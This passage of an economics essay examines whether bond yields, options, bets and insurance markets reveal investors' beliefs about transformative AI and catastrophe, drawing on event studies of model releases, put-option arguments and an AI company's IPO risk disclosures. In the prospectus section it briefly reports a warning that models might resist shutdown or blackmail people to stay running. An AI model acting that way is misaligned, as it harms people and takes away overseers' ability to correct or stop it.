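Axios' *The bond market's new bet on interest rates* (2026) reported in July that real yields were rising even as expected inflation fell. The article points to government deficits, a possible defence build-up, heavy corporate borrowing, and a Federal Reserve that wants to restore its reputation for fighting inflation. *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences* (Nagel, 2026) describes a slower process in which people base their long-run inflation expectations on the inflation they have lived through, and the interaction between those expectations and monetary policy can shift real rates for long periods.

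Policymakers disagree about the direction of some of these effects. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Stephen Miran, as a Federal Reserve governor, argued that recent fiscal policy such as higher tariffs was putting strong downward pressure on the natural real rate. His colleagues have also debated how AI affects that rate.

AI may already be raising interest rates because technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin pointed to this borrowing, including a bond of about $27 billion from Meta. Borrowing on that scale pushes rates up by making savings scarcer, but a company needs to expect only a decent profit to do it. So even if AI had caused the whole rise in real rates, that would not show that investors expect the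 economy to grow by 30% a year or humanity to die out.

Halperin noted that the 30-year real rate, then 2.75%, was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He took this as evidence that investors are not confident of 30% growth at any time in the next few decades. He also said that even 5% growth would be astounding, but that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected it.

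Chow, Halperin and Mazlish originally offered two explanations for low long-term interest rates. Either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. Only the first is reassuring, and we cannot tell from the yields which is right.

### How closely rates follow expected growth

In the 2023 draft of their paper, Chow and colleagues tested the growth half of their theory on data from many countries. They used ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters in 89 countries. They measured real rates from inflation-linked bonds and also, for a larger group of countries, by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. After adjusting for the risk that governments default, they estimated this equation:

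$$\Delta r_{i,t} = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta E_t(g_{i,t}) + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $\Delta r_{i,t}$ is the change in country $i$'s ten-year real rate between two surveys, and $\Delta E_t(g_{i,t})$ is the change in its expected growth. The coefficient $\beta$ is how much the real rate tends to rise when expected growth rises by one percentage point. The constant $\alpha$ is any average drift in rates, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is everything else that moved them.

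Estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 0.23 to 0.99, depending on how Chow and colleagues measured rates and growth and on whether they compared consecutive surveys or surveys two or five years apart. Every estimate was positive, as the theory predicts. But changes in expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in real-rate changes. When they compared levels instead of changes, expected growth explained 27% of the variation in real rates for inflation-linked bonds and 1% for the larger sample.

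This makes it very hard to infer growth expectations from a modest change in rates. At the average $\beta$ of 0.53, the 0.3-point rise in the US ten-year yield since 2022 would correspond to about 0.6 points of extra expected growth a year. But the rise could just as easily reflect no change in growth expectations, since at least 90% of the variation in the data comes from other factors.

Chow and colleagues think a shock as large as transformative AI would outweigh the other influences. That is plausible if investors are confident the shock is coming, but the regressions include no comparable shock. The main estimates exclude cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys, to limit the effect of outliers. A jump to 30% growth would be nearly sixty times that cut-off.

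They also found that high real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. This suggests that investors' long-run expectations predict growth somewhat. The evidence is weaker than the number of data points implies, because ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine years. The British data begin in 1985, so they cover fewer than four separate decades. None of these tests involves extinction risk, and no comparable series of forecasts exists for it.

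### Bond yields around new AI models

The level of interest rates reflects news about AI along with all other news. Andrews and Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI news by studying yields around dates when investors were likely to learn something about AI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They expected investors to learn from a new model about the pace of progress as well as about what AI could already do.

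Long-term yields fell around these releases. The average decline in Treasury yields exceeded 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and lasted about six weeks after the release. Most of the movement began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which is less surprising given that outsiders often see models early. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

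Andrews and Farboodi looked at two windows, one covering 15 trading days on each side of a release and the other covering 30. Sixteen of the 30 dates fell in 2025, so the longer windows overlap so much that they cover the whole of that year. To deal with the overlap, they estimated:

$$\Delta y_t = \sum_{\tau}\sum_{j=-b}^{b} \alpha_j\,1\{t=\tau+j\} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\Delta y_t$ is the change in a bond's yield on day $t$, $\tau$ is a release date, and $b$ is 15 or 30. The indicator $1\{t=\tau+j\}$ equals one if day $t$ is $j$ trading days after release $\tau$, and zero otherwise. Each $\alpha_j$ is the typical change in yields on that day of the window, and their sum is the total change around a release. If a day falls in several windows, the method assumes that the effects of those releases add together.

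Many things moved bond yields in those three years, so Andrews and Farboodi needed to know how often arbitrary dates would give equally large results. In their permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of fake release dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real ones, and repeated the calculation for each set. This test assumes that companies' release dates are effectively random within a year. The assumption would fail if, for example, one company rushed out a model because a rival had just released one.

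Their time-shift test avoids that problem by keeping the release dates fixed and sliding the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It assumes instead that yields behave broadly the same way throughout the period. It also needs a long run of data after the last release, so it uses only the 22 dates before July 2025.

Andrews and Farboodi then asked whether the falls depended on what investors had learned. Users of Metaculus predict when a company will announce the first general AI system, under a definition that includes robotic abilities and an adversarial Turing test. Andrews and Farboodi labelled a release "faster" if the median predicted date became earlier around that time and "slower" if it became later. They counted 17 faster releases and 13 slower ones.

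The p-values in the table show how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. They include a correction for testing many maturities and two kinds of bond.

| Releases | Test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Faster | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Faster | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
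| Slower | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Slower | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for all the releases together is borderline. Doubling the smaller of the two windows' p-values gives a combined p-value of 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. The evidence is stronger for the faster releases, with p-values of 0.014 and 0.06.

The lack of a significant result for the slower releases is weak evidence that they had no effect, because 13 dates is a small sample and yields are noisy. A more useful comparison ranks all 30 releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved. In the 15-day windows, ten-year bond yields tended to fall most when the forecast moved closest, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 for Treasuries and 0.6 for TIPS. The corrected p-value across all the bonds was 0.003 in the 15-day windows but 0.441 in the 30-day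 windows, so this result depends heavily on the choice of window.

Andrews and Farboodi checked whether a few unusual dates could explain their findings, such as 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any single date made little difference. Leaving out two or three could remove the statistical significance for the faster releases, though yields still fell. Yields at longer maturities also still fell after they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. They got similar results using fake release dates drawn from days with other scheduled news, such as Federal Reserve meetings and inflation reports.

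### The opposite result for open models

Almost all the models in that study are closed, meaning the company doesn't release the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download an open model's weights, modify them and run the model on their own computers. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, started with an earlier version of the data, in which the only open models were DeepSeek's, and added open models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, Google and OpenAI. His sample has 24 closed and 23 open models, released between late 2022 and August 2025.

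Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 13 to 18 basis points around releases of closed models, much as Andrews and Farboodi had found, and rose by 11 to 15 basis points around releases of open models. Across all 47 models, the effect was close to zero. The difference of 27 to 30 basis points between the two groups is the most certain result (p < 0.01). The rise around open models is less certain, and in some of his checks Björkegren could not distinguish it from the general trend in yields.

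This makes it harder to read the falling yields as investors' judgment of AI, because open and closed models use much the same technology. Open models tend to be less advanced, and many come from China, but Björkegren found no consistent difference between stronger and weaker models, between those near the frontier and those behind it, or between Chinese open models and others. He suggests that investors may care about who will profit from AI. Open models might also lead a wider range of firms to borrow money to build their own systems, which would raise interest rates. Or the release dates may have coincided with unrelated market movements.

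The two papers also disagree about the Metaculus forecasts. Björkegren found that it made no meaningful difference whether a release moved the expected date of general AI closer or further away, while Andrews and Farboodi found that nearly all of the effect came from releases that moved it closer. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the releases that moved the date closer, but the statistical evidence was weaker. The samples and dates differ, so both findings could be correct. But with only a few dozen releases, a few unusual months can determine which way of dividing them appears to matter.

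### What the falling yields could mean

Yields would fall if investors became less worried about extinction when new models came out. Andrews and Farboodi tested whether this could fully explain the fall in yields by comparing the prices of an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS bond that pays out on the same date. Extinction risk cancels out of the ratio of the two prices, and so does the chance of a post-scarcity economy, in which an extra dollar is worth nothing to anyone. The ratio would therefore have stayed the same if only beliefs about those two outcomes had changed.

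The ratio did change, with ordinary Treasuries becoming more expensive relative to TIPS. The difference was marginally significant for bonds of nine years or more and grew stronger at longer maturities. Changing beliefs about extinction or post-scarcity therefore can't be the full explanation, although they could be part of it. Investors may also have lowered their long-run inflation expectations, which would make ordinary bonds more attractive.

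To put numbers on the possibilities, Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model of the real interest rate that investors can lock in today for a period starting ten years from now. For a period lasting $n$ years, the change in that rate around a release is approximately:

$$\Delta f \approx \Delta\delta + \gamma\,\Delta g - \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,n\,\Delta Var$$

Here $\delta$ is the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or post-scarcity), $g$ is expected growth, $Var$ is uncertainty about growth, and $\gamma$ is investors' risk aversion. If releases had made investors more uncertain about growth, rates would have fallen more at longer maturities. Andrews and Farboodi found almost no such pattern, so they concluded that uncertainty played little part.

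The remaining fall of 0.098 percentage points per release comes from the first two terms. If it all came from extreme outcomes, the average release lowered their annual probability by 0.098 points. If it all came from growth and $\gamma$ is 2, the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 points. The fall could also come from any mixture of the two.

Added up over 30 releases, these numbers would mean that the annual probability of an extreme outcome had fallen by 2.93 percentage points. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors would have had to start in late 2022 with a probability of at least 2.93% a year, or about a one in four chance per decade. It would be surprising if investors had believed this before most of them had heard of ChatGPT, and even more surprising if they had abandoned the belief as AI improved.

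The total is also hard to reconcile with the change in yields over the whole period. The 30-year TIPS yield rose by about one percentage point between the end of 2022 and December 2025. If the releases lowered long-term real rates by almost three points, other forces must have raised them by almost four. It seems more likely that the effects don't add up in this way, either because some faded or because the estimates are too large. Andrews and Farboodi themselves regard the magnitudes as surprisingly large and the model's assumptions as implausible, and they discuss several alternatives.

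One is Maresca's second model, in which AI enriches people who own risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more. Ricardo Caballero has proposed a version in which nobody needs to become poorer. If AI mostly enriches wealthy households, which save a larger share of what they have, total savings rise and interest rates fall.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron have suggested that good news about AI makes US government debt safer. Faster growth would bring in more tax revenue, so investors would accept a lower yield on Treasuries. Andrews and Farboodi partly tested this idea with credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. The price of five-year swaps on US government debt showed no clear pattern around the releases, even though five-year bond yields fell. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out for longer-term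 debt.

The remaining explanations are hard to separate because they all predict the same fall in yields. One is that investors became less afraid of an extreme outcome, another is that they became more afraid of a disaster that would leave survivors, and most of the others don't involve catastrophe. To tell them apart, economists would need to know how much richer or poorer the buyers of safe bonds expected to become, and bond prices don't contain that information.

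None of the explanations easily accounts for the difference between faster and slower releases. If good news about AI progress lowers yields, bad news should raise them, and it didn't. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "slower" releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the forecast probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around slower releases and 1.3 points around faster ones. But that forecast had already passed 95% by autumn 2023, so almost all of this evidence comes from the first few releases.

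People have drawn opposite conclusions from this research. In September 2025, a post on Marginal Revolution reproduced the abstract of an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?" and answered the title's question with "No". That version covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version concludes that investors take the possibility of economy-wide effects seriously.

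The two readings can be reconciled, because investors could take AI seriously and still become less inclined to expect an extreme outcome. The first reading is based on the direction of the change, since a growing belief in explosive growth or extinction should raise yields, and they fell. The second is based on the fact that yields moved at all, which suggests that investors thought AI mattered to the whole economy. Björkegren's pooled result casts doubt on both readings, because it suggests that AI releases as a whole may have had no lasting effect on yields.

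### Share prices and a dystopian essay

Share prices showed even less of a pattern. Andrews and Farboodi found that around the releases, the S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, whose chips many AI companies use, moved much as they did around random dates, except in a few short periods early in the windows. Because faster growth can push share prices either way, this lack of a pattern is consistent with many different beliefs about AI.

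Björkegren found hints that Nvidia and other large technology companies did worse around open releases than closed ones in 2023 and 2024. He also found some signs of higher expected volatility around open releases, which is closer to the market fear Cowen has in mind. Both results are too imprecise to support strong conclusions. Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, and commentators blamed DeepSeek's release of its R1 model a week earlier. Investors were worried about competition and the return on AI spending, which have little to do with whether AI is dangerous.

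A warning about AI's consequences tests whether investors respond to fear more directly than a model release does, because a release mainly shows what AI can do. One possible test came in February 2026, when the research firm Citrini published an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. In the memo, companies have replaced office workers with AI, laid-off workers have stopped spending, and falling demand has pushed companies to automate even more. The essay spread widely and the stock market fell. David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin for the Mercatus Center, was careful to say that the market had "allegedly" responded to it, since the main evidence was the timing.

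Halperin saw the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. If the essay did cause the fall, this supports Cowen's view that investors will sell when they read a plausible account of trouble a few years away. It also casts some doubt on their judgment, because Halperin didn't find the essay's economics coherent. The essay describes a disaster in which shareholders lose money but survive, so investors who believed it had an obvious reason to sell that investors expecting extinction would not have.

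## Options, bets and insurance against an AI catastrophe

A market can signal a danger only if someone can profit by trading on it. Cowen's argument therefore depends on such a trade existing, and in August 2026 he named one.

### Cowen's put-option challenge

Cowen recommended put options that are far "out of the money", which let the holder sell at a price well below the current one. They are cheap because they pay only in a severe crash. On Marginal Revolution, he told worried people to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on these puts and keep the rest of their money in the market. If the crash never came, they could think of the cost as the price of insurance they hadn't needed. His advice assumed, as his 2023 column had, that there would be a period of great alarm before the end. He now expected this in many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all.

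Cowen was answering the science journalist Tom Chivers, whose median expectation was that AI would boost the economy enormously, so he thought betting against the market would be a terrible idea. Chivers also saw a real chance that AI would kill everyone, but in that case the bet would be pointless. Cowen replied that the same person can hold shares for the boom and a few puts for the crash. He gave people little credit for owning AI shares, since shares tend to earn a normal return even for someone whose reasons for buying them are wrong. "It is your shorts, whether explicit or implicit, that reveal your true soul," he wrote, meaning the positions that gain when prices fall.

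Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, agreed with Chivers. Safety advocates had advised him to buy Nvidia shares or take a job at Anthropic for the stock. Some recommend call options on index funds, which pay if the market rises sharply. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that the transformation could lead to extinction, but only the first belief helps an investor much in deciding what to buy. Yglesias argued that, in financial terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He conceded that it was a little embarrassing for them to be so hard to tell apart from optimists.

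This explains why worried people own AI shares, but it doesn't explain why they own no puts. Whether puts are worth buying depends on their price and on how the disaster would unfold.

### What a put would have to pay

Consider a put option that lets its holder sell a share index in one year at 30% below today's level. Suppose it costs 1% of the index's value. The standard Black–Scholes formula gives about the same price if the index has a volatility of 29% a year, the safe interest rate is 4% and the dividend yield is 1%. At that price, $10,000 buys protection on $1 million of shares.

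Let $p$ be the chance of a visible crash during the year, $q$ the chance that the holder survives to collect and the contract is honoured, $X$ the payoff, and $c$ the premium. Buying pays on average if:

$$p\,q\,X > c$$

If the index has fallen 60% when the put expires, the holder can sell a position worth $400,000 for $700,000, a payoff of $300,000.

| Fall in the index | Payoff on a $10,000 premium | Annual chance needed if $q$ = 1 | Annual chance needed if $q$ = 0.5 |
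|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $100,000 | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | $300,000 | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 80% | $500,000 | 2% | 4% |

A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years is a chance of about 1% a year. If four in five such catastrophes would begin with a 60% crash, and the puts were certain to pay, payouts from an AI crash would average about $2,500 a year for a premium of $10,000. On these assumptions, the puts are a bad purchase for anyone who thinks the chance of the crash is below about 29% over the decade.

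That is too harsh on Cowen, because the puts also pay in crashes that have nothing to do with AI. If those crashes return half the premium on average, the chance of an AI crash needed to break even falls to about 15% over ten years. The moderate pessimist still loses about $2,500 a year on average.

People buy insurance even though they lose money on it on average, because it pays when they need money most. In the earlier example of a disaster that cut spending by 40%, an extra dollar was worth about 4.6 times as much to survivors as before. At that rate, the $2,500 is worth more than $11,000 to the buyer, which covers the premium even without counting ordinary crashes. The multiple applies only to the first dollars of a payout, because each dollar makes the buyer less poor and the next one worth less. Even so, Cowen is right that someone with a moderate fear of a survivable crash has good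 reason to buy at least a few puts.

The case for buying puts weakens quickly as the warning time shrinks. With six months between the crash and the worst of the disaster, a holder could sell the puts and spend the money on safety or pleasure. With only a week, the exchange might close before the holder can sell, and there would be little worth buying anyway. With no warning, the puts pay nothing. Cowen added on Marginal Revolution that people who buy puts out of savings and then die suddenly have not had to consume any less. That is true of people who would have left the money in the bank, but people who expect extinction have reason to spend their savings now, and buying puts leaves them less to spend.

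Not knowing when the crash will come is less of a problem than it seems because, as Cowen pointed out, a buyer can replace the puts each year instead of needing a ten-year contract. At $10,000 a year, a buyer who waits ten years for the 60% crash spends $100,000 to collect $300,000.

The path of prices matters more. Suppose the index falls by 25% a year for three years. Shares lose 58% of their value, yet a person who bought a new put each year and held it to expiry collects nothing, because no single year's fall reached 30%. Or suppose AI first produces the boom that Chivers expects. If the index doubles and then falls by 60% within the same year, it ends only 20% below where it started, and the put again expires worthless. Buyers can reduce these problems by choosing a higher selling price or replacing their puts more often, but both cost more.

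Even if worried people took Cowen's advice, few others would notice. If 10,000 of them each spent $10,000 a year, the total would be $100 million a year. Investors paid about 800 times as much for shares in one AI company's stock-market debut in November 2026 (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*). Option prices would move only if large professional investors shared the fear. The lack of puts in worried people's portfolios is therefore some evidence about how they think, but it has little bearing on what we can learn from option prices.

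### Why professional investors might not trade on it

According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices reflect the available information, because anyone who notices that a price is wrong can profit by correcting it. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explain why prices can stay wrong even when some traders know it. The traders who correct prices mostly invest other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results. If a mispricing grows before it shrinks, a trader who bet against it loses money and the clients withdraw their funds. The trader then has to close the position just when it offers the best profit.

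Short sellers are the most exposed if the market rises before a catastrophe. Someone who has sold $1 million of borrowed shares loses $500,000 if the market rises by half, and the broker will demand more collateral along the way. Put buyers can't lose more than the premium, which is why Cowen could promise that his trade needs no leverage. But a fund that spends 1% of its assets on puts every year will be about 5% behind its rivals after five quiet years. The manager then has to persuade clients that buying the puts was good judgment, even though the event they insure against has never happened. Some investors did make fortunes on crash protection when Covid spread in early 2020, but they had to wait only weeks, while investors betting on an AI catastrophe might have to wait decades.

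A manager who fears extinction has even less reason to trade on it. Nobody will be alive to pay the bonus if the manager is right, and a wrong bet loses money for the fund and may get the manager fired. Ignoring the danger is therefore better for the manager's career, whatever its probability.

Critics of the interest-rate argument made by Chow and colleagues go further and say that most traders have no view on the risk of an AI catastrophe. A share price is informative about a company's profits because many people study those profits for a living. If nobody at a trading firm has estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, prices can't reflect any judgment about it. The S&P analyst gave this view some support when he told Peck that the end of civilisation never comes up in his meetings.

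Defenders of efficient markets answer that the warnings are public, so any trader who took them seriously could profit from everyone else's neglect. This is true of an AI boom, and of a crash with survivors if the trader can afford to wait. But traders have no reason to research a danger they can't profit from, so the market could be efficient wherever there is a profit to make and still contain no estimate of extinction risk.

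Rohit Krishnan reached a similar view in Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk*. He initially agreed with Cowen, reasoning that a pessimist who makes no trade must believe both that disaster is coming and that nobody else will be persuaded of it in time. Anyone who expects other investors to be persuaded should be able to profit when they are, for example by repeatedly buying long-dated puts. Krishnan thought this refuted the pessimists, but he changed his mind about those who expect catastrophe without warning. They have no bet available, though he also complained that their belief is unfalsifiable.

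### A bet that pays the pessimist first

Prediction-market contracts on extinction are nearly useless, because a "yes" share pays out only if everyone who could collect is dead. Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem in a 2017 bet by having Caplan pay upfront. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

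In effect, this is a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives. Doubling the money over 13 years amounts to a real interest rate of about 5.5%. If $P$ is the chance that the world ends first and $r$ is the real rate at which the borrower values money now over money later, the terms are fair when:

$$100 = \frac{200\,(1-P)}{(1+r)^{13}}$$

The break-even probability is 50% if $r$ is zero and about 35% if $r$ is 2%. The bet shows that the two men were willing to take opposite sides of a probability somewhere around this range, or at least to risk $100 to make a point. It doesn't show how far either man's estimate was from the break-even probability.

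Anyone who can borrow can make a similar bet without finding someone to bet against. A person who takes out a long-term loan and spends the money benefits now and never repays the loan if humanity dies out first. But lenders require income or collateral, which limits how much even a confident pessimist can borrow. A moderate pessimist would also gain very little, like the household in the earlier example.

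Caplan also takes a risk, because he collects only if Yudkowsky is able and willing to pay in 2030. That risk is easy to accept for $200 between acquaintances, but a lender putting up $200 million would want security. A borrower who has to set the money aside can't spend it before the catastrophe.

### What insurers' exclusions reveal

Insurers might provide a better signal than share traders because they price bad outcomes for a living and must keep money in reserve to pay for them. Many are now refusing to cover AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state filings which found that, by mid-2026, insurers in 49 US states had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies. These policies cover businesses against ordinary legal claims. The review counted filed exclusions, so it doesn't show how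 many customers have lost cover.

Insurers can have good reasons to exclude a risk even if they think its average cost is low, so these exclusions aren't necessarily the alarm that Cowen couldn't find in the markets. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect about 100 and will almost never see more than 130, so reserves of $130 million are enough. Now suppose that all the customers use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance that it fails for everyone at once. The average cost is still $100 million, but the insurer needs $10 billion to pay the claims if the model fails.

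AI could plausibly cause this kind of shared loss. One of Bloomberg Law's examples is an AI-enabled cyberattack that spreads through a supplier many companies use. An insurer would want to exclude that risk even if its staff had never thought about human extinction.

Claims over harms less extreme than a catastrophe also give insurers reason to be wary. EconoFact describes a Florida jury that held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its autopilot software and awarded the victims more than $240 million. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after discussing his mental health with ChatGPT, have sued OpenAI. Insurers have little experience of how courts will treat such cases, which makes it hard to set premiums.

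The exclusions are therefore evidence that insurers see AI losses as uncertain, potentially large and likely to occur together. They provide almost no evidence about the risk of extinction, since insurers would have written much the same exclusions if that risk were zero. They do undermine the broader claim that financial firms have shown no concern about AI, although the concern is about harms for which somebody could sue.

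Some insurers sell dedicated AI policies, whose prices could in principle reveal more, but Bloomberg Law found that these policies also have large gaps. Some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain. That condition may be hard to meet, since Anthropic itself says that developers can't fully control what a model does. These policies are least certain to cover an AI system that acts outside its instructions, which is central to the catastrophe argument, so their premiums mostly reflect narrower risks.

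The market for AI insurance may mature. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares it to cyber insurance, where insurers first found themselves covering losses their policies had not mentioned, then excluded them, and finally sold separate cover. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that this took roughly 20 years. Even then, cyber insurers never developed reliable ways to verify how well their customers protected themselves. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation safety, to give underwriters some of the data they lack.

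Better data on ordinary incidents would help insurers price those incidents, but it would help less with a catastrophe unlike any event in the database. Capacity would also still be a problem. Semafor reported in October 2025 that traditional insurers couldn't provide enough cover for the scale and risks of AI companies. Insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), and a catastrophe could cost thousands of times as much.

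Catastrophe bonds avoid part of this problem because investors hand over their money in advance. The investors receive extra interest but lose the money if a specified disaster, such as a hurricane, happens. The buyer of protection therefore doesn't have to worry that an insurer will go bankrupt. Krishnan imagined several AI versions, including a "Perennial AI Doom Swap" in which the buyer pays premiums indefinitely and collects if a defined event occurs. He invented them to show what such a bet would require, and he expected a bank to charge a great deal to build one.

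If investors traded a bond like this, its price would measure their fears much more directly than a share index does. Suppose they would lose their whole investment in an AI disaster that killed a million people, and they accepted three percentage points of extra interest for bearing that risk. This would imply that they put the annual chance of the disaster at no more than about 3%, since some of the extra interest would compensate them for uncertainty. But the price would still not measure the risk of extinction, and the parties would have to agree in advance on how to decide whether AI had caused the deaths.

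### Harms that nobody has to pay for

Even a perfectly informed insurer covers only what its customer might have to pay, which can be far less than the full damage. For example, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for an accident at a US reactor at $560 million, with private insurers covering the first $60 million and the government covering the rest. Reactor operators now buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site and share further losses through an industry pool, which brings the limit to roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage beyond that.

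Because of the cap, the premium for a reactor is the same whether the worst possible accident would cost $20 billion or $500 billion. A low premium may be a sign that insurers expect few accidents, but it isn't evidence that they expect the worst one to be tolerable.

An AI company's liability is capped in practice even without such a law, because the company can't pay out more than it has. According to The Paypers, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. If one of its models caused $10 trillion of damage, at least 87% of the damage would go uncompensated, and shareholders would lose no more than the value of their shares. Anthropic's share price and insurance premiums would not reflect the uncompensated damage, even if every investor and insurer foresaw it.

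Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to make companies account for some of this missing cost before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become uninsurable catastrophes. Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected cost of $10 million. If the same flaw has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident for which victims can sue, a court could add $1 billion to the damages in that case. The company's expected payment in extra damages would then be $10 million, equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe.

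Weil would also require AI companies to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to estimate the danger and demand precautions. A blog post from LawAI, a research institute, points out that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood against fire gains from safety measures that individual homeowners neglect, because each fireproof house also protects its neighbours. An insurer covering several AI companies might similarly gain from safety research that no single company would fund.

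Weil's proposal would put a price on catastrophic risk, which has none now, but that price would depend on a judge's or jury's estimate of the probability rather than a market's. If the court in the example put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000, the extra damages would be $100 billion.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned investors about catastrophic AI risks in the public prospectus it filed with US regulators on 26 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation. It also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

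KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 for Anthropic, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. But most of Anthropic's risk pages concern familiar business problems such as keeping staff and complying with regulations. The sentence about existential risk is also limited to advanced AI systems that lack sufficient safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse or weaponise them or let them act with great autonomy.

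Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. Others might suspect that talk of world-changing danger is a way to advertise a powerful product. Ordinary legal caution explains most of the facts. Companies that sell shares have to disclose what could hurt investors, and their lawyers would rather list a remote risk than face a lawsuit for leaving it out. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that a sprawling list of risks is common.

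Anthropic would probably have included the sentence whether its executives put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% or 20%, so its presence is weak evidence of a high risk. OpenAI has no public equivalent. It filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), but its chief executive, Sam Altman, signalled that it would hold off because of mounting safety risks.

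Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly, even though they had access to a formal warning about the end of humanity. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the company had aimed for a price of $70 to $78 a share and sold them at $83. The shares closed the first day at $97.17, although the Nasdaq had fallen by more than 11% since early October.

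The purchase may reflect doubt about the warning, but an investor who fully believed the warning could have bought the same shares, because the choice of shares matters only if humanity survives.

A moderate fear of extinction would also be hard to detect in the share price. A 10% chance that everyone dies before the company pays anything to its shareholders should take about 10% off the shares' value. At a market value of $1.3 trillion, that discount is about $140 billion. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers' estimates of a fair valuation fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November, after a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in technology shares. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and lost 13% by the close, which is more than the 10% discount.

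## How markets behaved before earlier catastrophes

Bond prices in London barely moved until a week before the First World War. In 1986, investors took only a few hours to single out the company responsible for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Cases like these help to estimate how likely prices are to stay calm before a disaster, and so how much today's calm should reassure anyone.

### Two world wars

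A Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. In *Earning from History?*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2008) tracked weekly prices through that summer. The yield on consols, the British government's perpetual bonds, fell slightly after the assassination, from 3.33% on 26 June to 3.29% on 17 July. Ferguson could find no English-language report linking the crisis to financial trouble before one in the London Times on 22 July. On 24 July, the day after Austria's ultimatum to Serbia, the yield had only returned to 3.33%. A week later it was 3.55%, which means the price of consols had dropped by about 6%. By then the stock exchanges of Europe and New York had closed, and London's stayed shut until January.

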